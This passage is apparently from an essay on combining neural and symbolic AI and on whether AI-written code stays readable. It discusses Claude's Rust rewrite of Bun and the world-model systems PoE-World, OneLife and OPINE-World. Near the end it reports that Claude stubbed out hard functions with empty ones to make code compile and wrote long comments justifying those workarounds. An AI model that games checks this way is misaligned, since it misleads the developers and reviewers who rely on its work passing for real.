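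Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, raised a more basic objection in a GPT-3-era interview with Communications of the ACM. He saw no need for a special mechanism to handle symbols and called explainability a "non-issue". The success of neural networks since then supports his view of what intelligence requires, but it doesn't help a bank that must give a rejected applicant accurate reasons for the decision.

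The optimists' broad definition also has a drawback. If AlphaGo counts as a hybrid, then a system can be a successful hybrid even though nobody can follow its most important judgements. How well a decision can be audited depends on how much of it the symbolic part makes. If a network only reads the income on a payslip and the bank's two rules determine the outcome, the applicant can check the figure against the payslip and dispute any later step. With a photograph of a weld, the hardest step is detecting whether there is a defect, which the network does before the trace begins.

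## Rules and programs written by AI

Designers have usually kept the symbolic part of a system small because people had to write it. Cyc's 30 million assertions took about 2,000 person-years. Language models can now write rules and programs with a small fraction of that labor, but this doesn't make the rules easier to read. People can still follow only about as many rules in a chain as they could in MYCIN's day.

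### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and tests JavaScript software. Until 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Forgetting to release memory, or releasing it twice, caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler catches many of these mistakes.

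Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once, did it in 11 days, using about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. A human team may have needed more than a year. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a nine-month estimate becomes about 18 months "if lucky", because the old program keeps gaining features while people are copying it.

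Claude translated Bun into Rust from a working program, which settled most questions about what the new version should do. Bun had more than a million automated checks, written in a different language from Bun itself, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another made corrections. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, and Claude worked through those before turning to the failing tests.

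AI can also write large programs without an existing program to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how three engineers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to produce about a million lines in five months. But people who commission ordinary software can usually decide what it should do, whereas common-sense rules have to match facts that nobody decides, such as when people smile. At Bun's price of about 31 cents per original line, writing Cyc's 30 million assertions would cost roughly $9 million instead of $200 million, but there would be no old program or test suite to check them against.

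### Many small programs for one game

A world model is a program that describes how an environment works by predicting what will happen after a given action. It can be tested against observations, and if a prediction is wrong, the program needs repair. AlexNot found its puzzle-solving programs by evolution, but several newer systems have a language model write the world model.

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In the second, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. From less than a minute of recorded play, a language model writes hundreds of small Python programs, each containing one causal rule. One rule might be that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2.

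PoE-World turns each program's prediction into probabilities, raises them to a power that acts as the program's weight, and multiplies the results. Here is an invented example in which the player presses left while standing against a wall:

| Horizontal speed | −2 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pressing left moves the player left", weight 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "A wall stops the player", weight 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
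| Weighted product | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 | 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 | 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 |
| Share of the total | 11% | 88% | 1% |

PoE-World has a language model propose rules as programs, sets the programs' weights by gradient descent, and discards programs whose weights fall too low. This avoids some of the difficulty of searching for rules, which are discrete and so give gradient descent no slope to follow.

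PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game, produced fewer than 100 lines and predicted that the player could fly. PoE-World, combined with a planning program, was the only method to reach the key. PPO, a standard way to train a neural network by trial and error, had scored no points after 20 million steps.

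In Pong, PoE-World lost by an average of about 12 points in games to 21. It did better than the other methods with little data, but PPO won by 17 points after 20 million steps. The world models were also far from exact. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted everything about the next frame correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

A person can read any one of PoE-World's rules in a few seconds. But as the wall example shows, a prediction may depend on several rules and their weights, so an auditor has to find all the rules that applied. The system also depends on symbols it didn't learn. It receives a list of objects from a separate detector, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch by hand for each game. They point out that the system can't learn directly from pixels.

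### Learning from a single life

Random events make it harder to tell whether a rule is wrong. If a zombie usually moves towards the player but sometimes wanders off, one surprising move doesn't refute the rule that zombies chase people. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system built for this sort of environment. It learns about Crafter-OO, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights. A language model explores the game for a single episode, with no score to pursue, and is told only to discover how the game works.

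OneLife's laws resemble the bank's rules. Each law has a precondition that determines when it applies and an effect that predicts particular changes. A law about zombies, for example, makes no prediction about the player's tools. When a zombie moves, training adjusts only the weights of laws that predicted something about that zombie. An auditor could also ignore the other laws, since they predicted nothing about it.

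To test the model, Khan and colleagues mixed the game's true next state with altered versions that broke its rules, for instance by giving the player a pickaxe without the necessary materials. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's method of setting the weights and 8.5% for random guessing. OneLife had the better average ranking in 16 of 23 scenarios. Both methods used the same exploration and law-writing procedure, so the comparison tests only how the laws are weighted, not the complete PoE-World system.

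OneLife also predicted the better of two plans in all three planning tests. In one, the better plan was to make a sword before fighting zombies. So an incomplete world model can help choose between plans, even if it usually fails to identify exactly what will happen next.

The exploration was unguided, but Khan and colleagues had rebuilt the game so that its whole state was available as text, with named objects and no hidden variables. OneLife therefore didn't have to discover what the game contained. Researchers can't rebuild a real place, such as a hospital or a street, in this way.

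### When nobody supplies the symbols

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, removes some of this help. The player receives a grid of coloured squares and has to work out which squares form objects, what the controls do, and how to win. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, describe a system that keeps three kinds of record as it plays:

- Notes in English hold guesses that are too uncertain to turn into code.
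- A table counts what happened each time the system tried an action on a type of object.
- A Python program finds the objects, predicts the effects of actions and plans moves.

The program must reproduce every earlier observation before the system can use it to plan. If a prediction fails during a plan, the system abandons the plan and later repairs the program. The system may also try an action just to find out what happens.

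The table helps the system invent new symbols. In one of the paper's examples, pressing right moved the player in six of ten attempts and did nothing in the other four. These games have no randomness, so mixed results suggest that the program is missing something. To score uncertainty, the system divides the count of the most common result by one more than the number of attempts, then subtracts that from 1, which gives 1 − 6/11 = 0.45. If it separates the attempts by whether a wall was in the way, the scores fall to 1 − 6/7 = 0.14 without a wall and 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 with one. The system then adds "blocked on the right" to the program as a named condition.

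The benchmark scores players by how few actions they need compared with people. With OPINE-World, Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 1.5% to 78.4% and finished 20 of the 25 public games. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.5% to 84.3% and finished 21. Without the table of uncertainties, Opus scored 58.2% and finished 12 games. It often failed because it never found information it needed. Both models are behind the leading models of late 2026, which may need less help.

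Courtis and colleagues also examined how the form of the program mattered. They gave every version the same 757 actions from one game, then tested the finished programs on situations they hadn't met. Separately, they changed how the game's sliding doors moved and counted the lines that each version rewrote:

| Form of the program | New situations predicted exactly | Lines rewritten |
|---|---|---|
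| Flexible, with notes | 83.9% | 5 |
| One large function for all the rules | 73.2% | 314 |
| Rules sorted by type of object | 64.4% | 230 |
| No notes or comments | 66.9% | Not tested |

These are averages over five programs and ten repairs, and accuracy varied a lot between programs. Even so, the large difference in repairs suggests that a well-organised program can be much easier to correct. Sorting rules by object worked badly because many effects involved several objects at once.

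The notes recorded why the system had dropped an earlier explanation and which questions were still open. Clancey found that MYCIN's rules lacked reasons of this kind. Recording them appeared to help the AI in addition to any human reader, since programs written without them were less accurate.

The flexible programs for this game averaged about 1,000 lines, which a person could read in about three hours at ten seconds a line. But OPINE-World works only where actions have definite effects and come in separate steps. Courtis and colleagues also note that agreement with past observations does not guarantee accuracy in situations the system hasn't visited, and that a single game can use up to 2 billion tokens. Blocks of flat colour are also much easier to divide into objects than a photograph.

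### An army of AI programmers

Explicit code could perhaps replace trained networks altogether if AI labour becomes abundant. Programmers and AI researchers debated this online in 2026, starting from a thought experiment in which an enormous number of superintelligent programmers write a chatbot by hand.

One participant, a former robotics developer, thought superintelligences might succeed in building the chatbot with enormous effort. They could write down vast amounts of knowledge in a form that another superintelligence could understand. But the developer expected the chatbot to be helpless against someone who tried to trick it in a new way. Coping with that would require a flexible view of the world, which would itself amount to a giant array of numbers.

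The developer also set the challenge of writing a function that counts the palm trees in a high-resolution photograph, given as an array of numbers. A 4K image has about 8.3 million pixels with three colour values each, so the function would start from nearly 25 million numbers, none of which means "leaf" or "trunk". The developer had met the same problem in robotics, where even the simplest workable methods for handling objects in clutter turned into masses of linear algebra and calculus. A program can be explicit, in that someone wrote every line, and still be no easier to follow than a neural network.

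Another participant answered that neural networks learn poorly from few examples, such as when a robot has to learn on the job. Newton's laws would predict the positions of the planets better than a network trained on 10,000 observations of them. PoE-World provides some evidence for this. It started from fewer than 1,000 frames of Pong, and PPO needed over a million steps to overtake it. But Newton's laws start from the positions of planets and PoE-World starts from a list of objects, so neither shows how to recognize a palm tree from pixels.

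A third participant pointed out that fuzzy categories don't rule out explicit reasoning, even if classical logic handles them badly. PoE-World's weighted rules are one way to allow for uncertainty. The participant asked critics to name the property that would make explicit code impossible, and suggested three:

- Each mechanism might affect so many cases that nobody could change it safely.
- A mechanism might depend on too many quantities at once for anyone to reason about it.
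- Training a network might always be more efficient.

The army of programmers could help with the third problem if its labour were cheap enough, but it wouldn't solve the other two, which are versions of the claim that rich domains don't divide into parts people can name. Ruthenis's agenda assumes that they do. The Python programs that replaced attention heads show that some parts of a language model can be described briefly, but the heads they replaced most successfully were often unimportant.

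### Five million lines of Python

Steven Byrnes illustrated what AI-written code for a rich domain might look like by comparing an image classifier that has 100 million weights with one made of 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. He thought the Python would be only slightly easier to understand.

At ten seconds a line, one person working eight hours every day would need nearly five years to read the Python once. They would then have to work out what each name stood for by comparing the variable with many pictures, as with the relabelled sprinkler. At an hour per name, this would take 500 people about a year. A government or a large company could afford that, but could hardly repeat the work whenever the program changed.

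Byrnes was replying to someone who thought that code had a much larger advantage. Their example was arithmetic on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can learn to do this with Fourier transforms, which represent the numbers as waves, whereas a programmer would take the remainder after dividing by 12. The same person added that people can prove things about Python code and simplify it without changing what it does. They suspected that a readable image classifier might need only hundreds of lines, though it would be less accurate.

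Byrnes answered that clock arithmetic isn't typical, because the Python version has no unlabelled parameters. People can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, and Byrnes was certain that hundreds of lines of code couldn't describe them. Simplifying the code would help a little, but the visual world would still be complicated.

The figures of 5 million lines and a million names are guesses, since nobody has built such a program. The meaningless names are also an assumption. Bun's Rust version has about 780,000 lines, and its names make sense because Claude took them from code that people had written. An AI programmer could also choose sensible names for a new program, but somebody would still have to check them. The comparison fits best where the useful concepts have no ordinary names, as with unit B in the bank's network.

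### Whether machine-written code will stay readable

The computer scientist Nir Shavit expects even ordinary software to become unreadable. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), Shavit argues that AI now writes clear code only because it learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, then played millions of games against themselves and found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit predicts that models trained to optimise code will likewise find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly", and that people will then test programs from outside, as scientists test physical objects, and rely on AI tools to establish that the programs are correct and safe.

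Part of this has already happened, although the code is still readable. The Bun rewrite added about a million lines. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take about 350 eight-hour days, and the whole project lasted 11 days. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but accepted the rest because of the tests and the AI reviewers.

Those checks missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. One such line performed an operation and checked that the result was right. Zig performs the operation in every version of the program, but Rust removes the equivalent line, including the operation, from the version released to users. The fault was easy to miss because the developers' own version worked, and anyone who read the Rust as if it were Zig would not have noticed it.

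The rewrite also offers some support for Shavit's claim about optimisation. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty ones and writing long comments to defend its workarounds. Sumner then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. This suggests that a review requirement can keep code clearer with modest extra effort, at least when the reviewers know what bad code looks like. But the review required two copies of Claude for each one that wrote code, and the reviewers shared whatever blind spots the model had.

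OPINE-World's results suggest that AI programmers might have reason to keep some of the clarity that people want. Its programs were more accurate with written notes, and the well-organised ones needed fewer changes. In these experiments, an AI that came back to a program without notes did worse, whereas Shavit expects comments to become unnecessary because the AI that wrote a program can always analyse it again. However, the advantage of notes may not last, and notes that help an AI needn't be in a language people can read.

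Developers could also train models to write clear code, for example by rewarding code that another programmer can correctly modify. The chess analogy would then be weaker, because AlphaZero got no reward for moves that people could understand. A reward for clarity could fail if models learned to write persuasive comments instead of clear code, as Claude briefly did with Bun. Testing whether a reader can predict what the code does would be safer.

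Nobody knows how much such training would reduce performance. The nearest estimates are for neural networks trained with few active connections to make them easier to interpret. One estimate is that a usefully simple network requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for the same ability. A developer of one such method considers that pessimistic because the team had made little effort to make training efficient.

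Requiring readable code probably reduces performance more in some tasks than in others. Stockfish's developers gave up a readable evaluation for 80 to 100 Elo points, and in a chess program there was little reason not to. A lender that must give accurate reasons for refusing credit has a strong reason to want clear code, and its rules may be short enough that it would lose little performance. If its staff can't follow a program, they can ask an AI for a clearer version and test it against the old one. Such a rewrite used to take a team months, so companies seldom rewrote a working program just to make it easier to read.
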